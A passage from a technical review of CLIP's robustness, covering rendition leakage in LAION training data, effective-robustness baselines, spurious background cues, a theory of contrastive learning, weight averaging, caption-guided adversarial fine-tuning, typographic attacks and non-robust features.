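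The choice of similarity measure probably doesn't undermine the result. One CLIP model might miss matches that another would catch, but when the calculation was repeated with a larger one, the two models' scores for how similar each sketch is to its nearest ImageNet image had a correlation of 0.87.

More seriously, the procedure equalises only the distance to the nearest neighbour, not the number of neighbours. After the removal, LAION-200M still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to some sketch was more than 90% of the cut-off, while ImageNet had 131,000. The pruned model still saw vast numbers of drawings, including many of the tested classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that drawings of other animals and objects remained, and left open whether CLIP might combine, say, sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog. They said that testing generalisation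 to a truly new style would need a classifier that could find every drawing in the training data, and doubted that anyone could draw the line fairly. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo on a photographed arm counts as a drawing.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), a team with several of the same members, built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They counted images that preserve fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, as renditions. Ambiguous images, such as tattoos on a clearly visible arm, went into a third group. One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images, and two others relabelled a sample of 3,000. The majority vote matched the original label for 93% of the sample.

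The team used these labels to train classifiers, tuned them to be right about 98% of the time when they labelled an image natural or a rendition, and sorted LAION-200M with them. At least 7.9% of its images, or 16 million, are renditions, compared with about 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 experiment removed the images closest to any of the six test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or around 11 million, were renditions, so it left most of the renditions in place.

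The team then trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on LAION-Natural, a dataset they built from 57 million natural images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on 57 million random LAION images and on a mixture in which renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images. They also cleaned the test sets, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain some ordinary photographs. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the cleaned sets. The photograph column averages five sets, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. The rendition column averages seven, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and several from the DomainNet benchmark.

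| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, when its training data contained none, but it lost no accuracy on photographs. The random sample used for comparison contained roughly 4.5 to 8 million renditions, so a fairly small share of the training data accounted for the difference. The loss was about the same for training sets of every size from 4 to 57 million images. Training on natural images alone also brought CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch much closer to that of ImageNet-trained models.

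The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in its ambiguous images as well as its renditions, but the mixture has no ambiguous images and scored just as well, so renditions alone are enough to reach that score. The study didn't control which objects appear in each dataset, and a class that people draw more often than they photograph would be harder to learn from LAION-Natural. The 17.81% could therefore understate how well CLIP does on styles that are completely new to it. It could also overstate this, because classifiers that are right 98% of the time could leave about a million misfiled images among 57 million.

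The measurements of the two studies agree, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their 2024 result "directly challenges" the 2023 study. In 2023, CLIP lost little when drawings very similar to the test images were removed from its training data, but in 2024 it lost most of its advantage when all drawings were removed. The 2023 training data still contained more renditions than the random sample that was enough for 39.58% in 2024. The later study does overturn the suggestion that CLIP had learned features that carry over to new styles, because CLIP needs to have seen some drawings, even if none of them closely resemble the test image.

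Some ability carries over from photographs to renditions, since 17.81% is far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes. Photographs also make drawings more useful, because models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A likely reason is that the model learns what a magpie is from the photographs and how pictures lose their texture from the drawings. Kempf and colleagues' experiments suggest that models don't automatically combine the two.

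### Measuring CLIP against its own training data

If CLIP has already seen drawings in training, its ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor predictor of its accuracy on sketches. Shi and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 and found that the average effective robustness of LAION-trained models vanished when the baseline also used accuracy on held-out LAION images.

Part of the effect comes from how robustness is measured and is unrelated to sketches. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on CIFAR-10, and tested both on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of images of the same ten classes. The ImageNet models had an effective robustness of 3.91 points when the baseline used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, but 0.56 when it also used ImageNet accuracy. These models had not learned from captions or a web crawl, but they looked robust because the first baseline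 used only accuracy on the other models' training distribution.

The correction is much larger for sketches and artwork. Shi and colleagues applied it to LAION-trained OpenCLIP models that were not used to fit the baseline. When the baseline used ImageNet accuracy alone, the models' effective robustness was 39.80 points on ImageNet-R and 38.92 on ImageNet-Sketch. With the two-accuracy baseline, it fell to 7.49 and −1.31.

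The method assumes that ImageNet and LAION are fairly similar to each other compared with a set of sketches. The 2024 count of renditions in LAION casts doubt on that. Accuracy on held-out LAION images probably reflects some skill with drawings, so a model with an effective robustness of zero may still be better at sketches than an ImageNet-trained one. Shi and colleagues raise a similar concern themselves, noting that test sets made to be unfamiliar may now be familiar to models trained on web data.

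### Misleading cues that CLIP learned from the web

Web data can also teach a model to rely on spurious features, which are properties that go with a class in the training data but do not define it, such as grass behind cows. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A were hard for ImageNet-trained models partly because the spurious features those models had learned did not hold in those datasets, and CLIP may have learned different ones.

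CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, tests whether CLIP relies on an image's background. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photographs from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife sightings, covering 45 kinds of animal that correspond to ImageNet classes. One part shows the animals against common backgrounds and the other against uncommon ones. CLIP models did reasonably well on the common part and significantly worse on the uncommon part, and the CounterAnimal paper concluded that CLIP relies partly on the background. Knowing many visual styles doesn't help here, because every picture is an ordinary photograph.

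The drop is consistent across models, but its cause is disputed. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found a gap of more than 5 points for every CLIP model it tested. It also applied OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its background before classification. For some models the gap hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 and 6 for a larger ViT-H/14. Removing the background should have closed the gap if it was causing those models to fail. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the drop to other differences between the two parts, namely viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. That fits Tu and colleagues' finding that unusual poses hurt CLIP more than unusual backgrounds.

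Waterbirds isolates the background better, because its makers pasted pictures of birds onto scenes of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested whether OpenAI's CLIP could tell waterbirds from landbirds in these images. CLIP labelled 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds correctly on land and 90.5% on water. The background clearly affects CLIP's accuracy here, although a duck pasted into a forest is more unusual than most real photographs.

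CLIP does not necessarily rely on spurious features more than other models do. *From What to How* (2025) tested several CLIP Vision Transformers on ImageNet's classes and found them more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. They did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, as with the two kinds of crane, or when an image contained misleading text. Larger CLIP models did better throughout. Training on web data seems to have weakened some biases that models learn from ImageNet and added new ones from captions.

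### What "robust to natural shift" can still mean

For someone sorting a folder of sketches, it doesn't matter why CLIP recognises more of them than an ImageNet-trained model does. CLIP is robust in this practical sense because it has seen most kinds of picture that people put online, and it should remain so as long as its users' images are of those kinds.

CLIP's performance on sketches and other drawings may not carry over to other kinds of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) mention that a ViT-B/32 CLIP model does very poorly on two sets of unaltered images, scoring 7.45% on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and 12.96% on satellite images labelled by land use. Difficult class names may cause some of these errors, but such pictures are also much rarer online than drawings. A developer with a similar collection would learn little from CLIP's score on ImageNet-R.

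"Robust" can also mean able to handle a kind of image that was absent from training, which ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch measured for ImageNet-trained models. CLIP has little of this ability with drawings. The evidence comes from models trained on LAION, but the same limit probably applies to OpenAI's CLIP, since nothing in its design favours drawings. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and one trained on LAION-400M score nearly the same on ImageNet, at 63.38% and 62.94%. The LAION model scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and OpenAI's scores 10 points higher on ImageNet-A, which suggests that the two training sets differ in the kinds of image they contain.

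Having seen similar images in training explains much less of CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs. The model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so training on drawings adds little there. Training images that closely match the test images also add little. Removing the 266,000 LAION images closest to ObjectNet lowered accuracy on it from 43.99% to 43.73%. On ImageNet-A, the same LAION-trained model scored 23.33%, compared with 4.47% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, and removing the closest images again made almost no difference.

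General familiarity could still be the reason. LAION's natural images include objects photographed from many angles and in many places, and none of these studies removed every photograph with an odd viewpoint, as the 2024 team did with every drawing it could find. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of image if someone can label a small sample reliably. Labelling viewpoints is harder than labelling drawings, because there is no obvious point at which the angle of a chair becomes unusual.

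## What language supervision does and does not contribute

Fang and colleagues concluded that language supervision, which means training on captions instead of fixed class labels, contributes only indirectly to CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shift, by making varied images easy to collect. But captions might also change which features the image encoder learns from those images. At test time, the text encoder supplies the classifier, so nobody has to fit one to ImageNet's photographs. Training on text also teaches the model to read, so a wrong word written on an image sometimes causes it to misclassify the image.

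### A theory of cows on grass

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that captions change what the encoder learns, and that varied images do not fully explain CLIP's robustness to distribution shift. They prove this for simplified models. In their main example, most training photographs of cows show them on grass, which varies much less from one picture to the next than the cows do.

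Suppose that the label y is +1 for cows and −1 for another animal, say camels, which usually stand on sand. Each image has two features, both drawn from normal distributions:

animal ~ N(y, σ²), background ~ N(a, s²)

Here a is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and s is much smaller than σ because backgrounds vary less than animals. In the training data, a equals y with probability p close to 1. In the test data, a is +1 or −1 with equal probability regardless of y, so the background gives no information about the animal. The image and its caption encode the same two features in different ways.

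A supervised classifier, trained only on images and labels, learns to rely mostly on the background, which separates the training classes with much less scatter than the animal does. According to a theorem that Xue and colleagues take from earlier work, its test accuracy is at most two thirds. On images with the wrong background, such as a cow on sand, it is right at most a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

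Contrastive training sets a different task. The model has to match a picture of a cow with its own caption, and the other captions in the batch may include those of other cows. Grass doesn't help to tell them apart, because most of them have it, so the model has to learn how individual cows differ. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting. In their model, the learned similarity between an image and a text is a sum of products of their features, each weighted by how often the two features went together in training. The prompt for "cow" has the value 1 for the animal and 0 for the background, and an image's score for it is

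(1 + σ²) · animal + (2p − 1) · background

The model answers "cow" if this score is positive. With σ = 1, p close to 1 and almost no variation in the background, the score is 2 · animal + background. For a cow on sand, the score averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so it is positive 69% of the time. For a cow on grass, it averages 3 and is positive 93% of the time. The test set contains both kinds equally, so the accuracy is 81%. No classifier could exceed 85%, because some cows look like camels.

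The supervised model is still slightly more accurate on images like the training ones, so contrastive training improves effective robustness in this example, not just overall accuracy.

The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, concerns what captions mention besides the main object. If every training picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a supervised model treats green as part of what a tree is. A photograph labelled "wolf" may have a bare tree in the background, but the label gives the model no reason to learn that trees can be bare, whereas a caption that mentions the bare tree does.

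To formalise this, Xue and colleagues use 2m classes arranged in pairs. Each pair has a core feature whose sign tells its two classes apart, and a spurious feature, α times as strong, whose sign always agrees with the core feature in training and is random in testing. Both also occur, scaled down by a factor β, in images of all the other classes, where they vary independently. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, the supervised model scores at most 60%. The contrastive model scores 100% if

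β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β²

For these values, m has to exceed 1,792, which means about 3,600 classes. If the spurious feature is only twice as strong as the core feature, about 130 classes are enough. These figures don't describe real images, but they show that the mechanism needs many kinds of object that appear in one another's pictures. A web crawl contains more such objects than ImageNet does.

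### What the theory assumes

These proofs use linear encoders and a simplified version of CLIP's loss. The prompt for "cow" also has no grass component, because Xue and colleagues define it as the average cow when backgrounds are random. A real text encoder learns the word from captions of cows on grass. If the prompt also included the usual background, the score in the example would become 3 · animal + 2 · background, and accuracy on cows on sand would fall from 69% to 63%, which would weaken the result but not overturn it.

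The result depends much more on what the captions describe. So far they have described everything in the picture, including what makes this cow different from others. If the captions contain only "cow" and "grass", the two features get equal weight, the score for a cow on sand averages zero, and the model can only guess. Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference.

In the model with many classes, captions always mention the feature that identifies the class and mention every other feature with probability π. Accuracy jumps at a threshold:

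π̃ = ((1 + β)α² − 1 + β) / ((1 − β)β²(m − 1))

The model scores 100% when π, the rate at which captions mention the incidental features, is above the threshold, and at most 50% when it is below. With 1,000 classes, α = 2 and β = 1/3, the threshold is about 13%. When π is zero, the caption is just the label, and Xue and colleagues conclude that label-only captions bring no gain in robustness. That is clear for this model, though in the cow example, guessing is still more accurate on cows on sand than the supervised model, which gets one third right.

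Their experiments agree qualitatively with the theory. In the first, models had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high digits had a red one, while the test backgrounds were random. Contrastive training beat supervised training only when the simulated captions specified the exact digit. Specifying the exact shade of the background made little difference.

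Xue and colleagues then used two sets of real captions, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested on six shifted versions of ImageNet. They trained a small three-layer network on top of frozen pretrained encoders, varying its width to get models of different accuracy. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness than the supervised ones, and replacing the captions with labels reduced their effective robustness. In a separate experiment with encoders trained from scratch, removing the comparisons between images and captions of the same class also made the models less robust.

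However, the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary images, so they were about as accurate as the supervised models on the shifted sets. Xue and colleagues expect a clearer advantage with more data. The small-network experiments also test only what the network's three layers learned, and the effect of intra-class contrasting did not show up there.

### Why captions added nothing on ImageNet-Captions

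Fang and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet-Captions followed roughly the same line whether they learned from captions or labels. The theory predicts this result when captions contain little more than the class name, as much of the Flickr text in ImageNet-Captions does. A title such as "SILENT ROCKER" doesn't help a model learn how rocking chairs differ from one another.

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, provide separate evidence that the kind of caption matters. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive method that doesn't use text. Both models used the same images, the same distortions and the same ResNet-50 design, so the main remaining difference was that CLIP matched each image to a caption, while SimCLR matched it to another distorted copy of itself. They froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features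 for each of twelve other datasets, and averaged the accuracies.

The images came from three sources. MSCOCO has about 120,000 images, and paid annotators wrote five captions for each, with instructions to describe the important parts and avoid proper names. Conceptual Captions takes its text from web pages and filters it heavily. YFCC uses the titles that people gave their Flickr photographs, which mostly add context because people rarely restate what is visible. Santurkar and colleagues also tried replacing the original text with descriptions written by BLIP, a captioning model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

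| Training images | SimCLR (images only) | CLIP, original captions | CLIP, BLIP captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 | – |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.8 |

Training on 100,000 Flickr images with their original titles worked far worse than training without text. Replacing the titles with new captions recovered nearly all of the loss, so the images weren't the problem. Larger training sets compensated for poor captions, and above a certain size CLIP stayed ahead of SimCLR even when SimCLR had more images. Captions started to help at about 50,000 images for MSCOCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC. ImageNet-Captions, which also uses Flickr text, has slightly fewer than 500,000 images.

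Consistent and complete wording also helped. Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial captions for MSCOCO from its object labels. Captions that named every object, always with the same word, gave 59.2%, better than a single human caption. Naming a random subset of the objects gave 57.7%, and using random synonyms as well gave 56.6%. The benefit of naming every object fits Xue and colleagues' second mechanism, in which mentioning the other things in the picture helps. With human captions, letting the model draw on all five for each image raised accuracy from 57.5% to 61.3%.

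The two results could both be right if Fang and colleagues' captions were too few and too uninformative to add anything. But Santurkar and colleagues measured how well features transfer to other datasets, not effective robustness, and a feature can be useful for recognising flowers without helping on sketches. Fang and colleagues' frozen text encoder had also already learned from 400 million captions, which partly answers the objection that they used too few captions, but not the objection that the captions were uninformative. A direct test would train CLIP twice on the same varied images, once with detailed descriptions and once with class names, and compare the two models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

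Even if descriptive captions help, they may not explain much about OpenAI's model, because its captions came from the web and nobody outside OpenAI knows how descriptive they are.

### Why a fitted classifier loses the robustness

The zero-shot classifier has a clearer role. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness advantage shrinks when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels replaces the one that the text encoder generates. Both classifiers use the same image encoder and differ only in the weights that turn its features into class scores.

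Xue and colleagues' theory suggests this happens because the new classifier is trained with ordinary supervised learning. It will use any feature that separates the classes in ImageNet's photographs, including backgrounds that don't carry over to other datasets. The text-derived weights have never been adjusted to those photographs.

But the classifier need not come from text. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tests BiT, a model trained on labels from JFT, a very large image collection internal to Google. The paper matches JFT's classes to similar ImageNet classes and uses the model on ImageNet without further training. BiT was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP but had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP with a trained linear classifier had no effective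 robustness. Language makes it easy to get a classifier without fitting it to ImageNet, because a user can write down any list of classes, but a label-trained model can also provide one if its original classes cover the new ones.

Andreassen and colleagues also tracked effective robustness during fine-tuning, when a model continues training on a new dataset. Models that had first learned from a large dataset gained effective robustness early in fine-tuning and later lost it. Models that started from random weights never had any. By the end of training on ImageNet, a BiT model had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2, though it kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Training only the last layer gave similar results to training the whole network.

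A model can lose effective robustness while its accuracy improves on both ordinary and shifted images. Andreassen and colleagues fitted the ImageNet-V2 baseline as

logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896

CLIP's ViT-L/14 scores 76.2% on ImageNet, for which the baseline formula predicts 64.2% on ImageNet-V2. It scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. If fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy to 85%, the formula would predict about 75% on ImageNet-V2, and the model would need 81% to keep the same lead. Fine-tuning usually doesn't raise ImageNet-V2 accuracy that much, because it teaches the model features specific to ImageNet.

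The robust models also get some images right that standard models get wrong. Andreassen and colleagues collected the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that none of their standard models classified correctly. The best BiT model got 10% of these right at its peak of effective robustness (237 images from 198 classes), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through the 237 images and found no pattern.

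They tried several ways of keeping the robustness. In one, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet kept training on ImageNet images while it learned CIFAR-10. When it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, it still scored 63% on ImageNet, compared with 39% without those images, but its effective robustness was no better. Training on hard examples raised effective robustness but reduced final accuracy. None of their methods gave both high effective robustness and high final accuracy.

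### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT, a method that Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues developed for models like CLIP, gets much of the robustness back by averaging. It takes the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, and those of the same model after fine-tuning, θ₁, and combines them number by number:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs nothing extra to run. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it is more accurate on shifted images and keeps most or all of the gain on ordinary ones.

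When fine-tuning changes only the final linear classifier, averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models gives exactly the average of their scores. In an invented example where a positive score means the right class, the fine-tuned model scores +3 on an ordinary photograph of a magpie and the zero-shot model scores +1. On a sketch, the fine-tuned model scores −0.5 and the zero-shot model still scores +1. An equal average (α = 0.5) scores +2 and +0.25, so the combined model is right on both. This works if the two models make different mistakes and each is less certain when it is wrong than the other is when it is right. Andreassen and colleagues found that effectively robust models do make different mistakes from other models, and suggested combining them with other models for that reason.

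If fine-tuning has changed the whole network, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights no longer gives the average of the two models' scores. The result should still be close when the two sets of weights are similar, as they tend to be after brief fine-tuning with small steps. The method needs a good zero-shot model to start from, so it only preserves robustness that the original training data provided.

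### Does language help against adversarial perturbation?

The theory of cows and grass does not cover adversarial perturbation, because its test images combine features in new ways but are not searched for the pixel change that most harms the model's prediction. Captions alone clearly did not protect undefended CLIP from such changes, but language could still help alongside other kinds of training.

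*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* uses a frozen language model to help train image classifiers on ordinary labels. Explicit guidance adds a training loss that makes the similarities between images match the similarities between written descriptions of their classes. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a block taken from the language model before they reach the classifier. Unlike CLIP training, neither method uses captions of individual images.

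The study attacked these models on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of projected gradient descent and plotted their accuracy without tabulating it. Models with explicit guidance did better than the baseline at every attack strength. Those with implicit guidance did worse than the baseline under weak attacks and better under strong ones. They were also less accurate than the baseline on unaltered images (93.41% against 94.84%). These results are weak evidence of robustness because the attack was short and an extra frozen block might make the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model harder to fool.

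Explicit guidance raised accuracy under natural shift from 10.59% to 14.95% on ImageNet-R, and it raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 58.73% to 65.63%. On Waterbirds, which tests misleading cues, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.53% to 18.16% with explicit guidance and to 20.16% with implicit guidance, both still very low.

The meaning of the descriptions accounts for only part of the gains from explicit guidance in the study's control experiments, although the study attributes the gains to it. On a set of face photographs in which hair colour was a misleading cue to gender, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 61.28% to 72.11%. Giving each class the wrong description still raised it to 68.85%, and using a language model with random weights raised it to 67.25%. So roughly two thirds of the improvement would have come without correct descriptions.

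Language has a more specific use in adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on perturbed images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) points out that the text used to create the perturbations affects what the model learns to resist. TeCoA, an established method, perturbs each image to move it away from its class label, so the model learns to protect only that label. FARE uses no text and perturbs the image to move its embedding away from where it started. Waseda and colleagues combine FARE's aim with that of moving the image away from a detailed caption.

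A vision-language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, described each ImageNet training picture in about 50 words, and CLIP's ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned on images with perturbations of up to 4/255. The fine-tuned model was then tested with AutoAttack at the same budget on 1,000 images from each of sixteen datasets not used in the fine-tuning, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The table's first two columns are averages over those sixteen datasets, and all figures are percentages.

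| Guidance during fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Class labels added | 49.7 | 23.3 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Captions added | 51.6 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 25.2 |

Fine-tuning with captions gave 2.5 points more robust accuracy on average than fine-tuning with labels, which is more than sampling error would explain. But labels did much better on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. This supports Waseda and colleagues' explanation that labels make the model specialise in the classes it trains on.

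It is less certain which words mattered. Robust accuracy was 25.6% with only the nouns left in the captions, 24.3% without adjectives and adverbs, 24.0% with the words in random order and 23.2% without nouns. A bare list of nouns did almost as well as the full caption, although Waseda and colleagues emphasise the contribution of descriptive words. The texture dataset, whose classes are adjectives, is an exception, and removing nouns improved its score from 14.6% to 20.8%.

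The gain nearly disappeared for a larger model, CLIP's ViT-L/14. Average robust accuracy over twelve datasets was 24.66% with captions, against 25.53% for FARE and 24.95% for TeCoA. One dataset, a yes-or-no test on tissue images, accounts for much of this result. FARE scored 48.0% on it with and without an attack, which suggests that the model gave nearly every image the same answer. Without that dataset, the average is 24.3% with captions and 23.5% for FARE. Ordinary accuracy over the twelve datasets was higher with captions, at 57.18% against FARE's 54.54%.

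In both model sizes, nearly all the robust accuracy comes from training on perturbed images, and the choice of text changes it by a few points at most.

### Written words that override the picture

A typographic attack puts a wrong word on an image. Someone alters the image deliberately, so it is not a natural distribution shift, and the change is easy to see and needs no optimisation, so it is not an adversarial perturbation either. Fort's "BIRD" sticker on a dog was an early example. In RoZ, Wang and colleagues built a test of such attacks from the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and wrote its name at random positions, eight on ImageNet images and four on CIFAR-10 images.

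CLIP's accuracy on these images was on average 34.7 points lower than that of ImageNet-trained models. On the ImageNet images, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 68.66% and CLIP's scored 22.61%. Part of that gap is the 16 points by which CLIP's ResNet-50 trails on clean images. It is fairer to compare how far each model fell from its own clean accuracy, which was about 7 points for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 37 for CLIP's. For ViT-B/16, the ImageNet-trained model fell about 4 points and CLIP's fell about 21.

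Text written on an image also covers part of it, so a model can misclassify the image without reading the text. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how often models predicted the written class. On ImageNet, the label-trained ResNet-50 did so for 0.03% of images and CLIP's ResNet-50 for 40.42%. On CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, the label-trained ResNet-50 was only 13.90% accurate but predicted the written class just 8.16% of the time, so its errors came mostly from the text hiding the object. CLIP's ResNet-50 predicted the written class 99.40% of the time.

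Written words in an image may mislead CLIP because it contains "multimodal neurons", which Gabriel Goh and colleagues described in 2021. These units respond to a concept whether it appears as an object or as a written word. If the same unit responds to a picture of a magpie and to the word "magpie", writing the word on a photograph of a dog will push the image embedding towards the magpie prompt.

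Contrastive training encourages CLIP to develop such units. Web images often contain writing, such as text on signs, book covers and packaging, and their captions often repeat it, so a model that can read it can more easily pick the right caption from thousands. Xue and colleagues' first mechanism applies here too, because writing varies from image to image and captions mention it. The mechanism that is supposed to make CLIP attend to the cow could equally make it attend to the word "camel" on a sign beside it.

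More accurate CLIP models were not safer. The ResNet50x16, the most accurate of the six CLIP models in RoZ on clean ImageNet images, chose the written word for 50.22% of them. ViT-B/16 did so for 25.07%, about twice as often as the less accurate ViT-B/32 (13.07%). Learned prompts made little difference, and for the ResNets they made the attack slightly more successful. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP only with models trained on ImageNet's labels and photographs, so the models differed in both training images and supervision. Testing a model trained on the same web images without captions would show how much of the weakness comes from language.

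## The features CLIP learns and why small perturbations exploit them

Training on varied web images explains much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches, and training on captions may also contribute. Neither explains why changing each pixel value by at most four intensity levels makes CLIP mislabel a photograph. The best-known account of adversarial perturbations is based on the patterns a model uses to recognise things. A pattern can reliably predict the class in many kinds of picture and still be easy to reverse with a small perturbation.

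### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

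E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the images x and their labels y. The feature then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still points to the right class after an attacker has altered every image in the most damaging way:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those within the budget. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, so small perturbations can reverse its correlation with the class.

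For an invented example, suppose that each image consists of only two numbers, both normally distributed:

x₁ ~ N(y, 1²), x₂ ~ N(0.1y, 0.05²)

The first number, x₁, has a strong signal but a lot of scatter, while the second, x₂, has a weak signal but very little scatter. The sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of x₂ alone gives it 98% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.2 can lower the average of y · x₁ from 1 to 0.8, which reduces accuracy from x₁ alone to 79%. The same attacker can lower the average of y · x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces accuracy from x₂ alone to 2%. So x₁ is a robust feature and x₂ is a non-robust one, although x₂ is more useful on unaltered images.

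Ordinary training selects features only for how useful they are for prediction. The most accurate classifier for this example uses the sign of x₁ + 40x₂, which is right 99% of the time on unaltered images and 8% of the time under attack. A person who could see x₁ but not x₂ would not understand why the classifier makes these errors.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model of this type and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between distance under the attacker's budget and distance relative to how much the data vary. Under the budget, a change of 0.2 is equally large in x₁ and x₂, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation in x₁ and four standard deviations in x₂. They prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker can do the least extra damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

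### Do real images contain non-robust features?

To find out, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images that all appeared to have the wrong label:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". It still looks like a dog.
3. File it under "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
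4. Train a new classifier on these images, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they derived it from the old class by a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat. The table gives accuracy in percent on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
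|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence, because a classifier that had learned what dogs look like from those images would label every real dog a cat. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations. In the random version, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that the perturbations happened to strengthen, as Gabriel Goh showed in a published response.

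They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained model used. They started from unrelated images and altered each one until the model represented it in the same way as a given training image. A new classifier, trained on these images in the ordinary way, was fairly accurate both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model's features, the new classifier was accurate on unaltered images but had almost no accuracy under attack. The training images can therefore make a model vulnerable even when the training method stays the same.

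The theory could also explain why perturbations computed on one model often fool another. Two models trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one reverses it in the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. The RoZ results fit this pattern, since perturbations from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 did more damage to the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 than to CLIP's ResNet-50.

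Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial perturbation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer between models and that no classifier can learn anything useful from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions more broadly whether patterns that look like noise can be as useful as the 2019 experiments suggest. If they were, a model should also be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. This matters for CLIP because the features in those experiments came from classifiers trained on labels, whereas CLIP learns by matching images with captions.

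### The hypothesis for CLIP

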